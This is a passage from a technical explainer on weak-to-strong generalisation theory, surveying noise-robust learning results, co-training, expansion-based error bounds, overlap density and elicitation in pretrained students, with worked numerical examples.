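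The student can also end up worse than its teacher. Suppose its class contains only f₀ and f₁, and it picks whichever disagrees with fewer labels. Each disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the choice is arbitrary and the student's error is either 0 or 2η. In general, if a student's class contains the target, the function with the fewest disagreements differs from the teacher on at most η of the inputs, because the target differs on only η. That function is therefore wrong on at most 2η of the inputs. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, this training guarantees an error of at most 20%, while copying the teacher guarantees 10%.

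Learning theory has long had precise versions of this argument, in which an adversary corrupts a share η of the training examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied the case where each example is selected at random with probability η, and the adversary can replace the selected examples with anything. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε on both the yes-inputs and the no-inputs unless η < ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing an error below 10% on both thus requires a noise rate below about 9.1%. The result holds for every class containing two functions whose paired answers on some four inputs cover all four combinations of yes and no.

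Their proof also uses two targets. Under the first, copies of an input u make up a share ε of the genuine yes-examples, and the adversary passes off another input, w, as a yes-example. Under the second, u and w swap roles. After the corruption, the genuine input makes up (1 − η)ε of the yes-examples and the fake one makes up η. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), so the learner cannot tell which input is fake. The no-examples work the same way.

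Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied a stronger adversary that sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number replaced is still random and averages a fraction η of the sample. The lowest error any algorithm can guarantee against this adversary is 2η.

Both limits assume that the learner always gives the same answer to the same input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the best guarantees for a learner that may answer at random, using learned probabilities. The table compares the two kinds of learner, leaving out excess error that shrinks as the sample grows.

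| What the adversary does | Best guarantee, fixed answers | Best guarantee, random answers | Values at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples that chance selects | η/(1 − η) | ½η/(1 − η) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Selects and replaces examples | 2η | 1.5η | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Changes labels only | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |

A weak teacher is closest to the last row, because it does not change the inputs. The value of 2η for fixed answers arises when all the disputed weight falls on a single, very common input, with half its labels yes and half no. A learner with a fixed answer then gets either all of that weight right or none of it. A person who answers inconsistently could produce such labels, but a trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input could not. For such a teacher, the best possible guarantee is η, which a perfect copy of the teacher already achieves, so no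 gain is possible in the worst case.

### Errors that behave like coin flips

At the opposite extreme, each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that a learner can then get arbitrarily close to the target by choosing the function in its class that disagrees with the fewest labels.

To see why, consider a function that is wrong on a share s of the inputs. It disagrees with a label when the function is wrong and the label right, or when the function is right and the label wrong. This happens at the rate

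s(1 − η) + (1 − s)η = η + (1 − 2η)s.

The rate rises with s, so with enough examples the function with the fewest disagreements is also the most accurate. If the class contains the target, the student's error falls towards zero. Otherwise, the student still reaches its ceiling, which means a PGR of 1. The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, and when the class contains the target, it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate in the class.

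Random label flips increase the number of examples a learner needs. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, shows how these flips compress the statistics that the learner relies on. Suppose each label is flipped with probability η = 0.4 and the true answer is yes for 70% of some set of inputs. The share of yes labels will be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54%. If the true share were 50%, the share of yes labels would also be 50%, so flipping has reduced a difference of 20 percentage points to 4. The learner can undo the compression by dividing by 1 − 2η = 0.2, but this also multiplies any sampling error by five. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, the learner needs 25 times as many examples to compensate.

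| Share of labels flipped, η | Compression, 1 − 2η | Examples needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² also applies to other methods. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* covers any class with a finite VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The fewest-disagreements rule needs on the order of D/(ε(½ − η)²) examples to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do significantly better. Boosting has the same inverse-square dependence on the edge over chance.

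A teacher with 51% accuracy on a two-class task could therefore train a nearly perfect student if its errors were independent random flips and unlabelled inputs were plentiful. Computing power might still be an obstacle, because Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete even for some very simple classes of rules, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

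### When a fixed teacher's errors act like flips

A trained teacher does not flip coins. It repeats its mistakes, so the chance of a wrong label differs from input to input.

Angluin and Laird give a small example of how uneven error rates mislead a learner. The right answer to two inputs, a and b, is yes. Input a comes up 10% of the time and is mislabeled in 60% of cases, while input b comes up 90% of the time and is mislabeled in 48%. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is less than half, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of them. But the rule that answers no to a and yes to b disagrees with only 47.2%, and more data only makes the learner more likely to choose it. The learner's error is then 10%, far lower than that of its labels, but it always gets input a wrong.

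A fixed teacher's error rate on each input is either 0 or 1, so a student that can treat every input separately will eventually learn every mistake. But most students treat many inputs alike, because they lack the features to tell them apart or haven't yet learned to use those features. Within a group of inputs that the student treats alike, the share of wrong labels works like a flip rate. If the correct answer is the same throughout each group, and the teacher is right on more than half of each group, the student that disagrees least often with the teacher's labels is right everywhere.

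Two teachers with the same 40% error rate can therefore produce very different students. A student becomes perfect if its teacher mislabels 40% of every group, but it copies every mistake if its teacher mislabels all of some groups and none of the others. In the two-target example, exactly half the labels on the disputed inputs are wrong, so a student that treats those inputs alike can't use the majority to find the correct labels.

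Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, found a condition that makes a teacher's mistakes look random to its student. Each input has two views, and either one is enough to determine the true class. For a web page, one view might be the words on the page and the other the words in links to it. The teacher uses one view and the student uses the other. The two views must be independent given the true class. Among faculty home pages, for example, the words on a page must not help predict the words in links to it.

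Under this condition, among inputs of the same true class, the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to anything the student sees. They are effectively random, with one error rate for yes-inputs and another for no-inputs. Suppose half of all pages are faculty pages, and the phrase "my advisor" appears in links to 12% of faculty pages and 2% of other pages. A teacher that answers yes only when it finds this phrase is wrong 45% of the time. A faculty page has a 12% chance of a yes label regardless of its text, compared with 2% for any other page.

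A student that minimised disagreements with the labels would answer "no" to everything, because even most faculty pages are labelled "no". A student can do better by comparing how often each kind of page is labelled "yes" with the overall rate of 7%. If pages containing a word are labelled "yes" more than 7% of the time, that word indicates a faculty page. With enough pages, the student can separate the classes almost perfectly.

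Blum and Mitchell prove that even a very weak teacher can lead to an arbitrarily accurate student using only unlabelled inputs, if the student's class is efficiently learnable under random label flips. The teacher must answer yes on at least a share ε of the inputs, and a yes must raise the probability that the true answer is yes by at least ε. This ε can be small, but it can shrink no faster than polynomially as the inputs get longer.

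The result depends mostly on the independence condition. In Blum and Mitchell's setting, the unlabelled data alone rule out all but four classifications: the true one, its exact reverse, all yes and all no. The teacher only has to supply a slight bias towards the true one. Blum and Mitchell take this as a sign that full independence is less plausible than it first seems. For instance, a chemist's web page and the links to it are both likely to mention chemistry.

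*Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators Under Weak Dependence* (Blum and Mansour, 2017) relaxes the independence requirement. It gives an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers from two views of the data that may be weakly dependent. The algorithm uses unlabelled data and a single true label, which shows which class is which, but it also assumes that the inputs average to zero and lie at least a minimum distance from the boundary between the classes.

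### A near-random teacher with a student that could copy it

In co-training, the student cannot see what causes its teacher's mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, instead study a student that has all of its teacher's features and could reproduce the teacher exactly. They prove that this student can still become almost perfect when the teacher is barely better than chance.

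Each input consists of independent Gaussian features, and its true label is the sign of one of them, A. Each model has a few favoured features with a high variance, including A, and a vast number of ordinary features with a variance close to 1. Within each group, the teacher's features are a subset of the student's. The teacher learns from n true labels. The student then learns from m = n^u fresh inputs that the teacher has labelled yes or no, where u > 1.

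Both models are linear, and both use the smallest weights that fit their labels exactly. Because they have more features than examples, they can fit even the wrong labels. Fitting wrong labels often does little harm to predictions on new inputs, as with the student in Xue and colleagues' example that memorised noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

On a new input, the student's output is proportional to λA + g, where A and g are independent with variance 1. The term g contains everything the student has learned that is unrelated to the true answer. The probability that the output has the right sign is

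½ + arctan(λ)/π.

This gives 53% accuracy for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of signal to contamination, not on the size of the output.

Three exponents describe the student's features. There are n^p features in total, n^r of them are favoured, and the favoured ones have a variance of about n^(p−q−r), where p > 1, 0 ≤ r < 1 and 0 < q < p − r. The teacher has its own exponents p_T, q_T and r_T, with the same restrictions. It is convenient to write k = q + r and k_T = q_T + r_T. For a given p, a larger k means that the favoured features stand out less. The theorem then has these conditions:

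- **The problem is hard enough to be interesting.** This requires k_T > 1 and k > u.
- **The teacher is close to guessing.** If p_T + 1 < 2k_T, its accuracy tends to 50% as n grows.
- **There are enough teacher labels.** The student needs u > k_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2k).
- **There are not too many.** The proof requires u < (p + 1 + k − k_T)/2.

When all of these conditions hold, the student's accuracy tends to 100%. If u is below the threshold in the third condition but the others hold, the student's accuracy tends to 50%, like the teacher's.

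For example, let the student have p = 3, q = 1.6 and r = 0.5, and let the teacher have p_T = 1.7, q_T = 1.1 and r_T = 0.5. Then k = 2.1 and k_T = 1.6, and the student succeeds if u is between 1.8 and 2.1. The theorem concerns the limit of large n and leaves out constants, but n = 10,000 gives a sense of the scale:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 million | 1 trillion |
| Favoured features | 100 | 100 |
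| Variance of a favoured feature | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Labels | 10,000 true labels | 16 million to 250 million teacher labels |

If the student trained directly on the teacher's 10,000 true labels, it would also do little better than guessing, so using the teacher is better here. But with more true labels, the student would need only about n^1.2 of them, or 63,000, so each is worth about 250 of the teacher's labels.

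The student succeeds because it learns different features at different speeds, much as it does with early stopping. The teacher's labels depend only slightly on A, but always in the same direction, so the evidence for A grows in proportion to m, while chance correlations with any other feature grow only as √m. The teacher's systematic mistakes also grow in proportion to m, but they lie mostly in ordinary features, which have far lower variance in the student and so have little effect on its fit. With many more labels than features, this protection would disappear, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent would then imitate its teacher.

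The student's advantage must come from its features. If the teacher and student have the same three exponents, the theorem's conditions cannot all hold, so a near-random model cannot make itself accurate by training on its own labels.

Wu and Sahai don't expect a sudden jump from 50% to 100% in practice. In their simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually with m. The jump also requires the true answer to depend only on a direction that the student's features favour. If the match is imperfect, as is likely with real data, they expect accuracy to move between two intermediate levels.

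Wu and Sahai also extend the result to tasks where each input can belong to several classes. When there are many classes, a true label that names only one gives the student little information. A weak teacher that answers yes or no for every class gives it more, and they argue that training on the weak teacher's labels can succeed where training on the same number of ordinary true labels fails.

### Right signs and wrong sizes

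Under the quadratic limit, a very poor teacher cannot produce a good student. This is compatible with a near-random teacher producing a near-perfect student with class labels, because only squared error penalises an output for being too small.

With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the target f\* has a mean square of 1. For any teacher t that answers +1 or −1 and is wrong on a share η of the inputs, E[tf\*] = 1 − 2η, so least squares gives a student whose only feature is f\* the prediction (1 − 2η)f\*. This prediction has a squared error of (2η)², but its sign is right on every input as long as η is below one half.

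| Teacher's error rate η | Student's prediction | Student's squared error | Student's classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8f\* | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2f\* | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.02f\* | 0.96 | 0 |

The quadratic limit does not apply directly to these labels, because a teacher that always answers +1 or −1 is overconfident. Its answers have a mean square of 1, which is more than E[tf\*], so it is not shrinkage-optimal. Scaling its answers by 1 − 2η makes it shrinkage-optimal. With η = 0.49, the scaled teacher has a squared error of 0.9996, and under the limit no shrinkage-optimal student can have a squared error below 0.98. The student with the perfect feature now predicts 0.0004f\*, which has a squared error of 0.9992 but still gives the right class on every question.

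The successful student in Wu and Sahai's theorem behaves the same way. The condition k > u implies that its outputs on new inputs shrink towards zero as n grows, and its squared error therefore tends to 1. But the contamination shrinks faster than the signal, so the signs of the outputs become correct.

An output with the wrong sign differs from the true answer by at least 1, so its squared error is at least 1. A student's classification error therefore cannot exceed its average squared error, and a guarantee of low squared error also guarantees few wrong answers. However, a lower limit on squared error does not limit how few answers can be wrong.

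Shrinking the whole output leaves its sign unchanged, but losing only part of the signal can change the sign. Suppose the true answer is the sign of A + B, where A and B are independent Gaussian features with the same variance, and the teacher answers with the sign of A alone. The teacher is wrong when B has the opposite sign and is larger in size, which happens on 25% of inputs. Because the labels do not depend on B, a student with both features learns to answer with the sign of A, however many labels it sees, and is wrong on the same 25%.

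## Correcting wrong labels from similar examples

When a student treats a group of inputs alike, the correct labels in the group can outweigh the wrong ones. But real inputs seldom fall into separate groups. One film review may resemble a second, which resembles a third, although the first and third have little in common. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) therefore uses overlapping neighbourhoods instead of groups. It proves an upper bound on the student's error that can be lower than the teacher's error.

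Lang and colleagues' theory covers two gains. In label correction, the student gives the right answer to an input that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage extension, the teacher leaves some inputs unlabelled, for example because it answers only when it is confident, and the student does well on those inputs after training only on the labelled ones. Lang and colleagues bound the two gains separately because one can occur without the other.

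### Neighbourhoods and expansion

The neighbourhood of an input is a set of inputs similar to it, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a review. The theory allows any definition of similarity, as long as each input is also a neighbour of its own neighbours. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to that input and all its neighbours.

Expansion measures how well neighbourhoods connect the teacher's correct labels to its wrong ones. It is defined over labelled inputs with the same true answer. The condition covers every set of correctly labelled inputs on which some possible student is both right and robust, except sets that make up a share of q or less of the correctly labelled inputs. If a set's share is g, its neighbours must make up more than a share c × g of the wrongly labelled inputs. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the expansion.

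### When the bound falls below the teacher's error

For inputs with one true answer, let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. Let D be the share of these inputs on which the student disagrees with its labels, and R the share on which it is not robust. The theorem then states that

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR/(1 − 2α).

It requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the student may disagree with the labels or lack robustness on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs.

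The idea of the proof is that a robust student cannot copy a mistake without also erring on the correctly labelled neighbours of that input. For a two-class task and a student that is robust everywhere, the argument is short:

1. Suppose the student is right on a share g of the correctly labelled inputs. By expansion, these have neighbours among at least a share cg of the wrongly labelled inputs.
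2. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is also right for them. It therefore corrects a share b of the teacher's mistakes, where b ≥ cg.
3. The student disagrees with a label when it errs on a correctly labelled input or corrects a mistake, so D = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb. Its own error is (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b). Subtracting one from the other gives a student error of exactly D + α − 2αb.
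4. The limit on disagreement ensures that g is at least ¾, so b is at least ¾c. Putting this into step 3 gives the theorem.

Lang and colleagues also prove a sharper version that does not replace g with ¾. For a robust student it is

student's error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1))/(1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

The table applies both versions to a robust student whose teacher is wrong 20% of the time.

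| Expansion c | Disagreement D | Simple bound on student's error | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 23% |

In the top row, the student is right wherever the teacher is and corrects 80% of the teacher's mistakes, so its actual error is 4%. The simple bound guarantees a gain for a robust student only if D is below 1.5cα, which is 24% when c = 0.8 and 15% when c = 0.5. With this teacher, each percentage point of inputs on which the student is not robust adds two-thirds of a point to the simple bound. In the second row, the guaranteed gain would therefore disappear if the student were not robust on 6% of the inputs.

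This bound gets worse as the student disagrees more with the teacher's labels, whereas in the misfit theorem for squared error, more disagreement guarantees a larger gain. The results differ because expansion already forces a robust student to disagree with at least a share cα of the labels, and any disagreement beyond that minimum may be the student's own errors.

Blum and Mitchell's co-training is the special case in which an input's neighbours are all the inputs that look identical in the student's view. The student is then automatically robust, and independence between the two views makes c equal to 1. The sharper bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the formula for randomly flipped labels solved for the student's error.

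Complete robustness is a strong assumption, because it fails if a single odd paraphrase changes the student's answer. Lang and colleagues extend both results to students that give the same answer on most neighbours of most inputs. If a student's answer changes for 1% of random neighbours on average, then at most 5% of inputs can have the answer change for more than 20% of their neighbours. But the extended results also require expansion to hold after a small fraction of the links between neighbours is removed.

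### Inputs the teacher did not label

The argument for coverage extension uses links between unlabelled and labelled inputs. Suppose the student is robust and wrong on a share u of the unlabelled inputs. Its wrong answers carry over to their correctly labelled neighbours, where they cause disagreements with the labels. Its right answers carry over to wrongly labelled neighbours and cause disagreements there. If expansion is c in both cases, then

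D ≥ c(1 − α)u + cα(1 − u), and so u ≤ (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)).

With α = 20%, c = 0.8 and D = 20%, the student is wrong on at most 8.3% of the unlabelled inputs, provided q is also at most 8.3%. If only the links to correctly labelled inputs are known to expand, the bound rises to 31%.

### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the IMDb dataset of film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The rule labelled only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

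Measuring expansion required correctly labelled neighbours of wrongly labelled reviews. The rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, so it mislabels a negative review that calls a film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model first rewrote such reviews without either word, and GPT-4 then added the opposite word to a paraphrase. The film became "a horrible burden", which keeps the meaning but gets the correct label. A classifier trained on true labels checked that the sentiment had not changed.

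True expansion is the lowest value across all the sets a student could produce, and no practical method was available for finding it. Lang and colleagues trained five students on random subsets of the data and took the lowest value among them. This can overestimate expansion, although using only sampled paraphrases pushes the estimate down. They also prove that a finite sample is enough in principle, because the amount by which the sample overstates expansion shrinks with the square root of its size.

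The results below for labelled reviews give the worst disagreement and student error from the five runs, and use the sharper version of the bound.

| True class | Teacher's error | Measured expansion | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

In the worst runs, the student improved on the teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones, as the bound indicated. On average, the student was also slightly more accurate than the teacher on positive reviews (69.1% against 67.1%), but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The calculation leaves out the term for inputs on which the student isn't robust, so the figures in the bound column are not full guarantees. With this term included, the bound for negative reviews would stay below the teacher's error as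 long as the student wasn't robust on less than about a quarter of them.

Coverage extension was the more useful effect because the teacher had left 94% of the reviews unlabelled. On those reviews, the student's worst error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with bounds of 37% and 33%. The student's average accuracy over all reviews was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels.

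### A student that gains nothing from the same labels

Lang and colleagues also trained a student that saw only which words a review contained. It reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on true labels, so it could do the task well, but only 50.1% when trained on the teacher's labels. It matched the teacher's accuracy exactly on the labelled reviews and classified every other review as negative. Two words were enough to fit the teacher's labels perfectly, so using other words could not improve the fit.

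Earlier theory on weak supervision, the practice of training models on cheap labels from simple rules or other models, could not show a gain. Its error bounds ignored what the student could represent and how it trained, so they had to hold for the word-counting student too. For a rule like the one above, with equal error rates in both classes, a bound that Fu, Chen and colleagues published in 2020 comes to 4α(1 − α) on the labelled inputs. With a teacher error of 20%, that is 64%. The bound also counts every unlabelled input as an error, which is worse than guessing.

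Other work treated the wrong labels as random noise, which does not describe the mistakes of a fixed rule. A closer predecessor, the 2020 analysis of self-training by Wei, Shen and colleagues, used expansion and could show that wrong labels get corrected, but it required complete robustness on most inputs. Applying it directly to this problem would also need a teacher that labels at least two-thirds of the inputs.

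### What defeats the mechanism

Expansion fails when the teacher mislabels whole clusters of similar inputs. For example, if the teacher mislabels every horror film review and those reviews resemble only one another, none of them has a correctly labelled neighbour. A student can then copy all these mistakes without contradicting any correct label. In general, c cannot exceed the share of the teacher's mistakes that have a correctly labelled neighbour. If none do, c is zero and the bound is D + α, which is never below the teacher's error.

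Even perfect expansion does not help if the student distinguishes between neighbours. The word-counting student treats "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" as opposites, so the correct label on one does not help it label the other.

No choice of neighbourhood removes both problems. Larger neighbourhoods connect more mistakes to correct labels, which increases c. But to be robust, the student must then give the same answer to a wider range of inputs, and if a neighbourhood contains inputs with different true answers, a student that answers them all correctly is not robust.

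### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion is a property of the data, so choosing better data could increase the gain. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The teacher labels these examples reliably, so the student can learn the hard pattern from them, as in Oh and colleagues' two-signal model. Shin and colleagues call the share of such examples in a dataset its overlap density.

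The proof adapts one by Lang and colleagues to examples that have only the hard pattern. Expansion now runs from overlap examples with correct labels to hard-only examples with wrong ones. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of the hard-only examples of some class and c = 0.8. A robust student that agrees with every correct label on the overlap examples must correct at least 80% of the teacher's mistakes on the hard-only examples. If it disagrees with the teacher on 32% of the hard-only examples, its error there is at most 8%.

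This bound depends only on how well the overlap examples connect to the hard-only ones, not on the overlap density. The number of overlap examples still matters, because the labels on hard-only examples are too unreliable for the student to learn much from them. The effective sample size for learning the hard pattern is therefore the number of overlap examples rather than the size of the whole dataset.

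Real examples aren't labeled by whether they contain both patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones do in two steps. They first treat the examples on which the teacher has low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they count an example as overlap if its internal representation is similar to that of some hard-only example. They set the confidence and similarity thresholds with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted scores.

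They then trained students on sets of fixed size with different shares of detected overlap examples. In one group of experiments, Qwen1.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 19 datasets, with training limited to a linear layer. In another, a small neural network learned from combined hand-written rules on nine datasets. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples, but depending on the dataset, students did worse than their teachers, roughly matched them, or came close to their ceilings. The number of overlap examples also varied. The method found about 3,850 among 5,000 Amazon reviews, but only about 660 among 5,000 sentence pairs from PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

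Fewer wrong labels could also explain these results. The method assigns the teacher's low-confidence examples to the non-overlap group, so a training set with more overlap examples probably also has more accurate labels. Experiments on artificial data, where Shin and colleagues knew each example's type, help separate the two effects. Adding easy-only examples, which have reliable labels, did not improve the student on hard-only cases. Adding hard-only examples did not help either, because their labels were too noisy. Adding overlap examples did help, and most of the gain over the teacher was on hard-only cases. With very few overlap examples, the student was worse than its teacher even on easy examples.

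A developer can use the same estimate to decide where to collect unlabelled data. Shin and colleagues sampled repeatedly from several sources, favouring those with a high estimated overlap density while still trying less explored ones. In a test with one source at 90% overlap and another at 10%, this method produced better students than random sampling on some datasets. They do not expect it to work where overlap examples are scarce or hard to detect.

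### Bounds from disagreement alone

Without assumptions about neighbours, much less can be proved. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound the student's error on both sides for classifiers that output probabilities. They measure a model's error E by the average KL divergence of its predictions from the target, and the disagreement K by the average KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's. For some positive constant C,

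E_teacher − C√K ≤ E_student ≤ E_teacher + C√K.

The lower bound on the student's error limits the gain to C√K, so cutting the disagreement K to a quarter halves the largest possible gain. The upper bound is never below the teacher's error, so it limits how much worse the student can be but cannot guarantee any improvement.

These bounds are hard to call tight, because Yao and colleagues do not give a value for C, and a simple case shows that it can be large. Suppose the true answer is yes, the teacher gives yes a probability of 1%, and the student gives it 0.01%. The disagreement K is only 0.036, but the student's error is higher than the teacher's by 4.6, so C must be at least 24. With C = 24 and a teacher error of 0.5, the lower bound is above zero only if K is below about 0.0004. At any larger K, the bound does not rule out a student with zero error. If models can give the right answer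 even smaller probabilities, C must be even larger.

Yao and colleagues prove a separate bound for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They measure calibration error by adding up the average gap between the two for each class. The student's calibration error differs from the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−K)), with no unknown constant. For a two-class task with K = 0.01, the average gap for each class can differ between teacher and student by at most 10 percentage points, so if the teacher's gap is 15 points, the student's is between 5 and 25. At K = 0.1 the permitted difference is 31 points, so the bound is informative only for students that imitate their teachers closely.

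The bound on the student's error does not depend on the teacher's calibration, and good calibration does not imply accuracy. A model that always gives yes a probability of 50% on a balanced task is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia language models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues trained students to recognise which of two replies people had judged less harmful. More capable teachers produced more accurate students, which is consistent with the error bounds. As teacher size increased, the students' calibration error fell and then rose. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated. They suggest that a larger teacher may be harder to keep well calibrated even as its student disagrees with it less.

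## Students that start from pretrained knowledge

The quadratic limit assumes that the student always predicts zero before training. But large language models can often do a task fairly well before they see any of the teacher's labels, and a student that starts from a good predictor can end with a far lower error than the limit allows.

Pretrained features alone do not remove the limit if a new output layer starts from zero. Medvedev and colleagues explain that good features favour certain directions but no particular prediction. The limit no longer applies if the developer also keeps the pretrained output layer or adds a penalty for departing from the pretrained predictions.

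In the running example, where the labels are 0.9A + 0.3B, a new output layer on feature A ends with an error of 0.01. A pretrained output layer that already predicts A starts with zero error, but it keeps this advantage only if training stops early or a penalty holds it near its starting point.

### Moving the ball

The geometry behind the quadratic limit also applies to students whose predictions don't start at zero. Let s₀ be the student's predictions before training, L₀ their error, and t the teacher's predictions, which serve as the labels. Under gradient flow with fixed features, each component of the student's predictions moves some fraction of the way from its value in s₀ to its value in t. The predictions therefore stay in the ball whose diameter runs from s₀ to t, just as they stay in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to t when the student starts from zero.

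Whether the target lies in the new ball depends on the overlap between the two predictors' errors, r = E[(s₀ − f\*)(t − f\*)]. If r is positive, the distance from the target to the ball gives

√L_S ≥ ½(√(L₀ + L_T + 2r) − √(L₀ + L_T − 2r)).

A student that starts from zero has L₀ = 1, and with a least-squares teacher r = L_T, which recovers the quadratic limit. The zero predictor and the teacher both underestimate the target, so their errors point the same way and the ball between them does not contain the target. If r is zero or negative, the ball contains the target, and the geometry no longer rules out a perfect student.

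For example, suppose the student starts at A + 0.2C, where C is a feature unrelated to A and B. Its error is 0.04, the teacher's is 0.10, and the two errors do not overlap. The labels contain no C, so training removes C from the student. If the student adjusts C much faster than A and B, it unlearns its own error before it learns the teacher's, and stopping training at that point leaves its error close to zero.

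### A student that is already better than its teacher

If a student with L₀ = 0.001 moves 1% of the way towards the labels of a teacher with L_T = 0.5, again with r = 0, its error becomes 0.99² × 0.001 + 0.01² × 0.5 ≈ 0.00103. The quadratic limit for this teacher is 0.19, so this error is nearly 200 times lower than the lowest error a student starting from zero could reach.

Yet the labels did slight harm. If every component moves the same fraction of the way towards the labels, the best fraction is 0.2%, which lowers the error only from 0.001 to 0.000998. The student had almost all of its advantage over the teacher before it trained on the labels. Labels are much more useful when the student starts about as good as its teacher but makes unrelated mistakes. If both errors are 0.5 and r = 0, moving halfway to the labels cuts the student's error to 0.25. In general, a small move towards the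 labels helps only if r is less than L₀.

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalisation should count as successful only if the trained student beats both its teacher and the same strong model without any weak supervision.

### Teaching and elicitation

Labels can teach a student a task or elicit an ability it already has. In teaching, they supply information about the target that the student lacks. In elicitation, they only indicate which of the student's many abilities the developer wants.

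Eliciting a task the student already knows takes few labels. Suppose a student knows a thousand yes-or-no tasks perfectly, and any two of them have different answers on half of all inputs. The teacher's labels for one task are wrong 40% of the time, at random. The correct answers for that task differ from about 40% of the labels, while the answers for any other task differ from about 50%. About 1,150 labels are enough to identify the right task with 99% probability, and about 1,850 are enough if the student knows a million tasks. Once the right task is identified, the student's error on it is the same as before training, which is zero in this example, regardless of the teacher's error rate.

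A pretrained student's gain over its teacher is limited by how well it already knows how to do the task. The labels must also fit the intended task better than any other task the student knows. If the teacher's mistakes are systematic, another task may fit better, and more labels then make the student more certain to choose the wrong one. Predicting the teacher's own answers is one such task if the student can do it, because those predictions fit the labels perfectly.

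### Why plain fine-tuning can fall short

Somerstep and colleagues base their theory of elicitation on latent concepts, which are distinct ways of answering that a language model mixes together. In their model, each concept is a linear function of the input with its own weights, and the concepts are uncorrelated. The untuned student uses concept k with probability α_k. The target is a single concept. The teacher uses that concept but carries it out badly, so its weights only partly match the target's. The inner product of the teacher's and target's weights, c, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

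In one experiment, the concept to be learned is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answers in pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

They describe plain fine-tuning as fitting the teacher's labels with a pull towards the untuned student. This produces a weighted average of the two, and no choice of weights removes the error, because both put too little weight on the wanted concept. In the notation above, r = (1 − α)(1 − c), where α is the untuned student's probability for that concept. If the student divides its answers equally between two concepts, and the teacher predicts half the target plus an equally large unrelated error, then L₀ = L_T = 0.5 and r = 0.25. The best average then has an error of 0.375, which is lower than the teacher's but can't be reduced further by adding labels.

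Plain fine-tuning fails here in the sense that it never reaches the target, but it can still beat the teacher. The result also assumes that the student can represent all the teacher's mistakes and learns every component at the same speed. Neither limited features nor early stopping can then filter out those mistakes, which is why the conclusion is more pessimistic than most other theory. If the teacher's errors are instead independent random noise, plain fine-tuning does approach the target, but more slowly than with true labels.

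### Letting the student rewrite the labels

The alternative that Somerstep and colleagues propose is refinement:

1. Put several teacher-labelled examples in a prompt, followed by a new question.
2. Let the untuned strong model answer the question.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on such answers instead of the teacher's.

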